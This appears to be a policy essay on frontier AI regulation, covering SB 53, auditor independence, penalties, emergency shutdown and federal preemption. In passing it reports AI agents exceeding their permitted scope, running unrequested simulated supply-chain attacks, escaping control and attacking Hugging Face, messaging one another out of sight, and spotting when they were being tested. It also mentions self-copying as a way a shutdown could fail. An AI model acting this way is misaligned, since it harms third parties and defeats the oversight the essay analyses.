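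The fall is smaller than it looks. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* explains that the researchers changed their criteria in 2025 and covered some companies for the first time. Meta's drop from 60 to 31 is therefore partly a result of the new criteria. The index also covers subjects other than risk, such as training data and economic impact, so a company could score poorly and still publish good tests of dangerous capabilities.

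The wide variation in disclosure between companies is more informative than the trend. Stanford HAI concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on industry-wide incentives. If so, a legal minimum would matter most for the companies that disclose least, provided they are large enough for the law to cover.

Nobody appears to have published a systematic study of how well developers comply with SB 53, and existing criticism concerns the statute itself. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that the law makes developers disclose their intentions without verifying that they comply. The point about verification is right, but the rest is somewhat unfair, because large developers must also summarise their test results and follow their published frameworks. *Why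 SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that the state will have to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions to discover violations.

### What the UK institute added on Astra

OpenAI's summary of the Astra card calls the model better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning more likely to behave as its developer and users intend. The company had good evidence for this. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol. In another test, modelled on the breach of Hugging Face, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

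UK AISI ran simulations to test whether models would carry out supply-chain attacks that nobody had asked for. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder tampers with software that other people rely on. The institute reported on 28 September that Astra carried out these simulated attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Both accounts can be true. Astra may have learned to avoid one kind of forbidden target without learning to respect limits in general, and it may also be more capable of completing an attack it starts. The institute's result has its own weakness, described in OpenAI's card. If Astra attacked only when it correctly worked out that the targets were simulated, the test is much weaker evidence of how it would treat real ones.

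OpenAI discusses the institute's work in the card, and the day after the release Patience (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, reported the institute's finding that Astra went beyond its permitted scope in a minority of cases, even when the limits were explicit. But the card's opening list of the most important things to know leaves out this finding, though it prominently includes the claim of better alignment. Someone who read only that list would get too favourable a picture.

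Outside evaluators had limited time and access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with Astra and could read its reasoning for only two of them. Astra also showed that it had detected the testing in up to half of Apollo's samples, so Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way. UK AISI ran out of time for some of its planned tests of how easily a monitor could detect misconduct. SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". California could usefully interpret "extent" to include how many days the evaluators had, which version they tested and what they were not allowed to see.

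## Audits, penalties and emergency shutdown

A developer writes its own transparency report, and the evaluators it invites see only what it shows them. If a developer reports that testers got past a model's safeguards in 3 of 50 attempts, the state cannot tell whether the developer left out other attempts. To find out, the state needs an employee who is willing to talk, test results of its own, or an auditor who can read the company's records.

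### Employees who speak up

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger or using contracts to stop them from reporting it. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

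Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous employee reports, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and share the reports with their directors every quarter. The California Legislature exempted both whistleblower reports and incident reports from the Public Records Act.

The main weakness of these rules is that they protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes a safety researcher but probably not an engineer who maintains an internal software server like the one where OpenAI's agents left messages for one another in May. California's general whistleblower law would protect the engineer for reporting a crime or a breach of regulations, but the agents' message board was probably not illegal.

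Contractors are not covered either. An earlier version of SB 53 did protect them, according to an analysis by the California Assembly (2025). The non-profit news site CalMatters reports that the state's November 2026 recommendations would add contractors and former employees. That would help, but the engineer would still be unprotected unless legislators also stopped limiting protection to people who work on risk.

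### Tests by public bodies

A government can check some claims by testing the model itself, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with Astra. New York has launched a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review developers' safety frameworks. The Paypers reports that the centre has $55 million in donations and capital. The European Union appointed a panel of 60 independent experts in June. According to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), the panel can issue an alert about a model's risks, which activates the European Commission's powers to investigate.

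Such tests can show that a published score is wrong, but they reveal little about the company's practices, such as how many people can copy the weights or whether staff ignored an alarm. Somebody has to inspect the records and question the staff to find that out.

### What the audit laws require

Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. If an audit checks only whether a developer has kept its own commitments, a developer that has promised little will pass easily.

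California enacted two laws about auditors in September 2026, but neither requires developers to hire one. SB 813 tells the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also decide when to suspend or end a designation, for instance after a conflict of interest or a lapse in cybersecurity. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly says that nobody has to hire one of these organisations to develop or deploy a model. A developer might still want an audit, because it would be relevant but not conclusive evidence if somebody sued the developer over harm from the model.

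AB 1405 applies more widely, to anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law. According to CalMatters' summary, *AB 1405* (2026), the final version requires these auditors to join a public registry from 2029. People can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can remove the auditor and refer the case to the Attorney General.

An earlier version of the bill would have cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year, according to an estimate in the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The software industry's trade group, BSA (2025), opposed that version.

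The original deadlines were late for a technology that changes this fast. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September, brought the deadline for the SB 813 criteria forward from January 2028 to May 2027, and the deadline for the registry work from January 2029 to December 2027.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

SB 813 allows an auditor to accept payment from the company it assesses, at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This bars companies from paying for a favorable result, but it doesn't address the more common problem of auditors going easy on clients because they want to be hired again. Arthur Andersen had a reason to approve Enron's accounts even without a bonus for doing so, because it was earning about $50 million a year from Enron in audit and consulting fees.

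AI auditors already feel this pressure. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers. METR is a non-profit, so auditors can evidently feel this pressure without a profit motive.

The prospect of a job with the audited company is another source of conflict of interest. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from accepting employment with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The version that passed bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could apparently apply as soon as their work on it ends.

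Under the November recommendations, the state would license auditors and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise. It would also consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting developers choose. Licensing keeps out incompetent firms and gives the others a licence they could lose, but they still have to please the developers that hire them. Assignment addresses this conflict of interest more directly, because a developer cannot replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes.

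An experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence for assigning auditors instead of letting companies choose them. Factories there used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. For about half of the 473 plants they studied, Esther Duflo and three other economists instead assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much assignment achieved alone. AI auditors also have to make judgements that are much harder to recheck than a pollution reading. Still, the result suggests that who picks and pays the auditor matters a lot.

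Both remedies are weaker if there are very few auditors. Wiblin, who supports the recommendations, concedes that there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every developer in depth. If only three organisations could do the work, the state could not rotate them much, and revoking one licence would remove a third of the country's auditing capacity, so auditors might reasonably doubt that the state would ever revoke one. Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, raises the broader concern that overseeing AI may be impossible or too expensive, and that laws like SB 813 become outdated almost immediately.

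The shortage of auditors is a good reason to begin with a few important checks, such as whether a developer can detect an escaped agent. It is a weaker reason to delay audits, because few organisations will train auditors until somebody is required to use them. Only a handful of companies are large enough to need an auditor, but the state would probably have to pay well, since the people best qualified to audit a frontier developer can also work for one.

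### What a violation costs

An audit changes little if a company can cheaply ignore the findings. California's maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's penalty, like California's, applies only to large developers. In the European Union, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

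The table applies these maximums to an imaginary developer with revenue of $20 billion a year.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of annual revenue | Time the company needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| New York, first violation | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | 0.015% | 79 minutes |
| European Union | $600 million | 3% | 11 days |

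Suppose this company could release a model a week early by skipping a test that its framework promises, and that the early release would raise its revenue that week by 1%, or about $3.8 million. The shortcut would still be profitable after either American penalty for a single violation, even if the company were certain to be caught. The maximum European fine would make it unprofitable if the chance of paying the fine were more than about 0.6%. The Commission will rarely impose the maximum, but a fine one-tenth as large would still deter the company if the chance of paying it were above 6.4%.

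The American penalties look less weak for a smaller company. A developer just above the $500 million threshold would take about 18 hours to earn $1 million. A state could also allege many violations at once, although California would need 600 to match the European maximum for the larger company. Nobody yet knows how courts will count violations, so a false statement left on a developer's website for a month might be one violation or thirty.

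Some companies will comply because they want to obey the law, or because an investigation is unpleasant and distracts their managers. But a law should not depend on those motives when the temptation to break it is greatest. A penalty tied to revenue would work better than California's fixed maximum, which matters less to a developer as its revenue grows.

### The cases so far

California's largest case against a frontier developer relies on older law. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The complaint alleges a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order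 OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, which could cost far more than $1 million.

No court has made findings yet. Some facts are hardly in dispute, because OpenAI published an account of the attack. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the company has also admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. It remains an allegation that OpenAI misled the public about safety, obstructed the state's investigation and discouraged employees from speaking up.

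The state says OpenAI admitted to Attorney General Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, the company told the state about many more incidents than it has told the public. Bonta's office also calls the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", which may be a different count, since an agent can escape its developer's control without attacking anybody.

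OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found. It also points to the technical and independent reports it published, its stronger safeguards and its cooperation with the Attorney General. The complaint about being singled out is partly fair, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed breaches too, but it would not excuse misleading statements if Bonta can prove that OpenAI made them.

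This suit gives some support to the view that existing law is enough, because California brought it without a new statute. But Bonta sued four months after the attack, and a judgment may take years. He also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted correspondence. If that is true, California still lacks facts that an auditor with regular access could have collected at the time of the incidents.

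The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI developers and the European Commission's requests for information are at an earlier stage. Agencies use such inquiries to find out whether a company has broken the law, so an inquiry is not evidence that it has. However, the European Commission can fine a developer up to the same 3% for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a request.

### "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond"

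California's Government Operations Agency has proposed a much stronger system in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that Governor Newsom released on 18 November. He had asked for it in his September order, after the summer's breaches. The agency wrote it with the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside advisers: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

The largest change is that the state would set minimum standards for safety, security and transparency, instead of leaving each developer to write its own. Auditors could then measure a company against more than its own promises. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes these as standards for "all AI companies", but UA.News and Wiblin both describe duties for large developers. If they are right, the plan is narrower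 than the announcement suggests.

Licensed auditors would test models throughout training, development and deployment. They would have full access to the people and information they needed, far more than METR had at OpenAI, and would give the state their unredacted findings.

Wiblin adds that the developer would have to prove it met the standards, and that a court could forbid further development until it did. This burden makes sense because developers hold the evidence. But a standard might be impossible to meet if it required proof that a model could not help anyone build a biological weapon, since Anthropic is still unsure about that after years of testing. Developers can more reasonably be expected to prove that they ran specified tests, fixed the flaws they found and kept the weights where they said they did.

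The agency would shorten the deadline for most incident reports to 48 hours and require developers to report any loss of control, even if no one was hurt. The loss-of-control rule would have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

Newsom has changed his mind since vetoing SB 1047, which also included outside audits and a shutdown duty. PYMNTS's *Newsom Vetoes Controversial CA AI Bill* quotes his objection that a law covering only the largest models could create "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The new plan only partly addresses this. According to AVERI, a non-profit that promotes auditing of frontier AI, a company that invested heavily in AI research would count as a large developer whatever its revenue. This would cover a well-funded start-up with no product yet, but not a small laboratory with a specialised model for designing viruses.

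### Ordering a shutdown

Every large developer would need a tested plan for stopping its models, and an independent auditor would check that the plan worked. Developers would prepare these plans with their cloud providers, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The plans would cover halting training, disabling agents and restricting access. Testers would look for ways a shutdown could fail, such as a model copying itself to another server.

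The developer would act first. The state could step in if the developer was unable or unwilling to contain the danger and there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of people losing control of the model. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. For example, they might cut an agent's internet connection but leave the chatbot running for everyone else. They would lift the order once the imminent danger had passed.

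An order would take effect at once, although the developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it. The case for acting before a hearing is strong. The attack on Hugging Face lasted a little over two days, so a judge who took three days to decide would have ruled after it ended. But officials will sometimes be wrong, and their mistakes will be expensive. The imaginary developer with $20 billion in revenue would lose about $55 million a day while all its products were off, and its customers might lose more. Limiting officials to the least restrictive measure reduces this cost, and a legislature could reduce it further by requiring a hearing within a day or two of the order.

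"Serious risk" of losing control also needs a definition. A broad one would cover most of the breaches of 2026, including some that caused little damage, while a narrow one might cover nothing beyond "imminent catastrophe".

The emergency power would probably not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI itself did not know that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended. Such a power helps only when officials know which model is dangerous and its developer is failing to act. As the agency acknowledges, it would also do little about models running on servers the developer does not control.

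### Limiting AI that builds AI

The most contested proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input. Developers would report every quarter how they divided their computing power, including the share they used to automate AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk of catastrophe too great.

The report recommends that the state not impose a cap immediately, though some readers thought it proposed a ban. In *What they are saying* (2026), the Governor of California's collection of favourable comments, Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI jokes that the report announces "we're BANNING RECURSIVE SELF-IMPROVEMENT". The campaign site AI Special Session's *Newsom* quotes the recommendation against an immediate cap and opposes it. The campaign wants the cap now, arguing that it may be too late once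 the danger is clear.

A cap on automated research would be hard to write because, as Wiblin warns, companies could relabel research as something else. A model that writes faster training software is clearly helping to build its successor, but the same software might also make the company's existing products cheaper to run. A cap set as a share of computing power would also allow more research as a company grows. Under a 10% cap, a developer with 100,000 chips could use 10,000 for automated research, and if it expanded to 300,000 chips, it could use 30,000.

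The quarterly figures would be useful even if California never imposed a cap, because nobody outside the companies can currently tell how quickly this kind of research is growing. AVERI thinks auditors should make monitoring it their first priority.

### From recommendations to bills

None of this is law. Newsom wants his administration's draft legislation passed before he leaves office. KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) reports that he predicted his successor's team would get it passed but would take five or six months longer.

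Newsom has little time left. All pending bills died when the last legislative session ended on 30 November. The new legislature meets for about two hours on 7 December and then adjourns until 4 January, the day Xavier Becerra becomes governor. Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature, thinks a special session in December is unlikely, according to KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026).

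On 1 December Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations. He did not name them, but CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) notes that Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, has proposed one on safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Newsom also plans to issue an executive order in the second week of December so that agencies can start preparing, but it would not give the state any of the new powers.

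The comments that the governor's office collected are favourable, as one would expect, but a few are informative. Bullock had expected the shutdown proposal to be "kind of silly" and was pleasantly surprised. He also notes that the report leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the auditors, which may determine how good the audits are. Andrew Freedman of Fathom praises the report for endorsing independent verification organisations. Fathom has a stake in the idea, since the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists it as the bill's source. Anthropic says it is encouraged that the report advances the discussion of independent evaluation, which is not an endorsement of every recommendation.

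Becerra has promised to put standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority into law. He did not mention the cap on automated research, and Wiblin worries that it will be lost.

When a new law takes effect could matter as much as what it contains. CalMatters writes that a bill passed in a special session could take effect immediately, but Wiblin explains that such laws normally wait about three months after the session ends. If Becerra called a session on 4 January and it finished at the start of March, the rules would apply from about the start of June. A bill passed in the ordinary session would normally take effect in January 2028. Supporters would need two-thirds of both houses for a bill to take effect on the day it is signed. Democrats hold that many seats but would need nearly all their members to agree, which would give the members least keen on a shutdown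 power the most say over how strong it was.

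## Compliance costs, free speech and the split between state and federal law

Even if California passes its new bills, a court could strike down parts of them or Congress could override them. Companies that object to such laws say that complying costs too much, that publishing a risk assessment is forced speech, and that each state has its own rules.

### What compliance costs

Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the technology trade group CCIA, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

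About $561 billion of this total is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects if companies adopt AI faster, so the total depends heavily on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It does not measure what anybody spends on compliance, and it covers state AI laws in general. The same analysis counted 131 such laws enacted in 2025 and was published before Illinois passed its audit requirement. Even if the total is right, it doesn't show what SB 53 costs a frontier developer.

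Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a large developer needs 15 people at $400,000 a year each to write its framework, run extra tests and deal with officials, and pays $2 million a year for an audit. These invented figures total $8 million a year, which is 0.04% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion but about 1.5% for one earning $550 million. The complaint that fixed costs favour the biggest companies is therefore fair, at least among companies that the laws cover in full.

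AI companies already bear some of these costs. In a court brief defending another California disclosure law, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) argues that the burden is light, citing documents that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI already publish about their models.

Delaying a release could cost more than the paperwork. If a new model raises weekly revenue by 1%, holding it back for two weeks would cost a company with $20 billion in annual revenue about $7.7 million, nearly as much as a year of compliance. SB 53 imposes no waiting period, but a law that required an auditor's approval before release would.

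### Which companies the thresholds spare

Most start-ups avoid the heaviest duties in the state laws because their revenue is below $500 million. A fast-growing start-up also gets some warning, because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. If its revenue for the year passes $500 million in June, the heavier duties begin the following January.

Revenue is a poor guide to how much AI work a company does, though, so two federal proposals also count spending. One is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill. The other is a framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 and later turned into a draft bill, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The table applies each test to three imaginary companies that have all trained a model above the compute threshold.

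| Company's figures for last year | State laws: revenue above $500 million | FRONTIER Act: over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Anthropic's framework: more than $500 million a year from AI, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $100 million in revenue and $1.2 billion of AI spending | Not large | Large | Covered |
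| Laboratory with no revenue and $1.5 billion of AI spending | Not large | Not large | Covered |
| Software group with $800 million in revenue, $100 million of it from AI, and $200 million of AI spending | Large | Not large | Not covered |

Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in a statement from Representative Jay Obernolte's office that tying coverage to AI investment spares smaller innovators needless red tape. The bill does spare the software group, but it also spares the laboratory the heavier duties, which apply only to companies that meet both tests. Anthropic's proposal would cover the laboratory because meeting either test is enough.

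Smaller developers could still face penalties under the FRONTIER Act. Unlike California's penalty, the Act's penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day applies to any frontier developer that breaks the transparency and reporting rules.

Companies that have never trained a model may still be affected by the laws through their contracts with AI vendors. The law firm Baker Botts expects safety testing, incident reporting and security practices to shape these agreements in future. For example, a developer with 72 hours to report an incident might require a small clinic to keep logs and report strange behaviour within a day. The laws' revenue thresholds would not exempt the clinic from that clause. So far this is only a prediction, and a clinic with other suppliers to choose from could refuse.

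The compute threshold has the opposite problem, because it may exempt developers of dangerous models. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations today would take 8 × 10^25 next year, and its developer would have no duties under any of the three state laws. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires officials to consider such efficiency gains when they review the threshold, but it only lets them raise the threshold, and efficiency gains are mostly a reason to lower it.

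### Factual disclosure and forced opinion

A law that makes a company publish something regulates its speech, so the company can challenge the law under the First Amendment. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts use:

- Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Laws rarely survive.
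- Under the *Central Hudson* test for commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- Under the *Zauderer* test, the government may compel commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", as long as they reasonably relate to a substantial interest and don't burden companies unduly. Most disclosure laws that get this test survive.

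Much of the litigation is about where a given law falls between requiring a company to state facts and forcing it to express an opinion. A label giving the sugar in a drink is factual, but requiring the manufacturer to call its drink a menace to children on the label would be closer to a forced opinion.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked a state law that required social media companies to report on how they moderated content, using categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges decided that the required reports weren't commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. But they suggested that a state could make companies disclose their existing moderation policies.

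Another Ninth Circuit ruling is more worrying for AI laws. It blocked a California requirement that online services report the risks their products posed to children and how they would reduce those risks. The court objected that companies had to "opine on and mitigate" the risk of children seeing harmful content, which is close to requiring AI developers to assess and mitigate catastrophic risk.

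The court has also treated scientific disagreement as a form of controversy. It struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate for that reason, although it had earlier upheld a notice about radiation from mobile phones. AI developers could make the same argument, since experts disagree about catastrophic risk.

### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The main test so far concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires generative AI developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued at the end of 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Simpson, 2026, *xAI v. Bonta*) and arguing that it also compelled speech.

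Judge Jesus Bernal refused in early March to suspend the law. He found that xAI had not identified its trade secrets precisely enough, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. He thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models on the market. But he applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of the lenient *Zauderer* test, noting that the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* beyond misleading advertising. He found it too early to say whether the law required more than necessary, and said xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning in the end.

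xAI appealed. At the hearing on 18 November the Ninth Circuit judges seemed sceptical of its case and cited recent decisions upholding laws on drug prices and climate disclosure, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports. Judges' questions are a decent guide to a ruling but no substitute for one. California also has support from an unexpected direction. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about products, and the institute exists to defend free speech.

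### What the reasoning means for risk assessments

Most of SB 53 looks fairly safe on this reasoning. The framework is a policy the company has written for itself, much like the existing moderation policies that the *X Corp.* judges thought a state could ask for. Release dates, supported languages and test scores, even alarming ones, are plain facts.

The summary of catastrophic-risk assessments is the part of SB 53 most vulnerable to a free-speech challenge, because a developer has to judge whether its model could materially contribute to a catastrophe as the state defines it. California could reply that the child-safety law made companies judge other people's speech, whereas SB 53 makes them assess risks from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. That difference is real, but a court might not find it decisive, because some of the risk SB 53 covers comes from what a model tells its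 users.

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements, tie disclosures to a product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. For example, a statute could require a developer to "state each test, its result and the cut-off the developer used" instead of "state whether the model poses a catastrophic risk". Readers would then miss the developer's own judgement, which is often more informative than a table of scores. The state could still ask for that judgement in a confidential report, which should be easier to defend than compulsory publication. Confidentiality matters most for models used only internally, because a model that nobody can buy has only a weak connection to a commercial transaction.

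Sokhansanj and Arnold treat the AB 2013 case as the early test and say its outcome could affect similar laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. xAI published a frontier framework on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, while it was challenging AB 2013. Replacing state rules with federal ones would not remove the free speech problem, since the First Amendment also limits Congress.

### One company under three state laws

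The California, New York and Illinois laws will all be fully in force in 2028. A company with $2 billion in revenue that offers one frontier model in all three states could then probably write one framework and one transparency report that satisfy all of them. It would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to New York and Illinois and 15 days to report it to California, so it would make sense to send all three the same report within 72 hours. It would also file ownership and business information with New York and Illinois, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) explains, and hire an auditor for Illinois.

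This is only a nuisance for a company of that size, but it would become a larger problem if the laws diverged. If California licensed auditors and assigned them to developers, it might reject the auditor the company had chosen for Illinois, and the company would have to pay for two audits.

CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, argued at a debate on 1 December that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most and may drive some out of a state. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he cited online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the data they could use to do it. Those requirements seriously conflict, but the three frontier laws contain nothing comparable and require very little of small businesses.

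### The federal proposals

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with four colleagues. It covered frontier safety as well as matters such as layoffs and voluntary model testing. The same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The new bill is essentially a revised version of the draft's frontier-safety part.

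Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has published six principles instead of a bill. The table compares these principles with the other proposals, using the introduced version of the FRONTIER Act.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Cantwell's principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Major incidents, to the Department of Commerce | Prompt reports of material incidents, including loss of control |
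| Outside checks | Licensed verifiers, every six months | Annual audits for large developers; licensed verifiers as well for the largest | Regular reviews by registered evaluators | Independent audits before release |
| Enforcement | Up to $1 million per violation per day | The same, and up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | A federal judge can halt a model | Enforceable standards written by a federal agency |
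| State law | No state laws specifically on model development for three years | No new state duties on risk transparency, audits or incident reporting | Overrides some state laws on the same three subjects | Democratic proposals generally let stronger state laws stand |

The FRONTIER Act would fill several gaps in the state laws. A developer would have to report stolen weights or loss of control even if nobody was hurt, so the attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly have qualified. The developer would also have to send the government an unredacted copy of anything it redacted for the public. Because each day counts as a separate violation, a false statement left online for a month could cost up to $30 million. This rule looks clearly stricter than state law for long violations, though the Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the same rule in the June draft may be less strict because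 it limits the penalty for a continuing violation to $1 million a day.

The bill requires only the largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to use licensed verifiers. Developers would still choose their own verifier, but a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, which gives it a reason to be strict with clients.

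The verifiers would apply an odder standard, under which a developer's precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a million deaths has an expected toll of 100 deaths, so it might pass if its developer could show that it would save a thousand lives.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model for up to 45 days in an emergency, based on a preliminary finding. Anthropic's draft would make the department persuade a federal judge first. Requiring a judge's approval would better protect developers against a mistaken order but slow the response.

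Other members of Congress have proposed much stricter rules or different approaches. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists, and one from Representative Ted Lieu that would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. Trahan has also drafted a bill, the CLAIM Act, that would let people sue developers for harm their systems cause.

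### A single national rule or several state ones

Under the June draft, most of the imaginary company's state duties would lapse for three years, and the company would report to one federal office. Trahan's office preferred to say that the state laws would be "federalized", but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft did not distinguish this from preemption.

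The FRONTIER Act's clause is narrower but harder to interpret. It bars "new substantive obligations", which could mean that laws already in force survive. But according to the sponsors' summary, the clause is aimed at SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. If it displaces them, California's proposed 48-hour deadline and licensed auditors would presumably be displaced too. The state's proposed safety standards and shutdown orders might survive, because neither is obviously a rule about transparency, audits or incident reporting.

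On 19 November, Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand. This is simple to apply to a single deadline. The federal 72 hours would replace California's 15 days, but a state deadline of 48 hours would stand. It is harder to apply when a state law is stricter in one respect and weaker in another, so the statute should require courts to compare individual duties rather than whole laws.

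The best argument for a national rule is that catastrophes cross state lines. Even Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican legislator who opposes broad preemption, said at the December debate that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that extend beyond one state.

But state laws have been useful to Congress as models. Between June and July, Obernolte and Trahan replaced California's 15-day incident-reporting deadline with the 72-hour deadline used by New York and Illinois, and their bill uses New York's "reasonable belief" wording to define when the 72 hours begin. An early federal law that overrode the states might have locked in the weaker version. Fiefia objected to the three-year freeze in the June draft for this reason, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

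Relying on a single regulator also leaves no backup if that regulator fails. The FRONTIER Act partly reduces this risk by letting state attorneys general receive incident reports and sue. But if the federal Attorney General sues over the same violations, the state's case stops, and it resumes only if the federal case is dismissed without a binding resolution. A lenient federal settlement could therefore end a state's case.

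A federal floor with one shared reporting form seems the best compromise. It would remove most of the duplicate filing the three laws now cause, and a state could still act if the federal rule proved too weak. The industry would give up some certainty, but it has presented much less evidence of harm from these three laws than from state AI laws in general.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They are four votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate, and well short of the two-thirds in each house needed to override a veto from President Trump.

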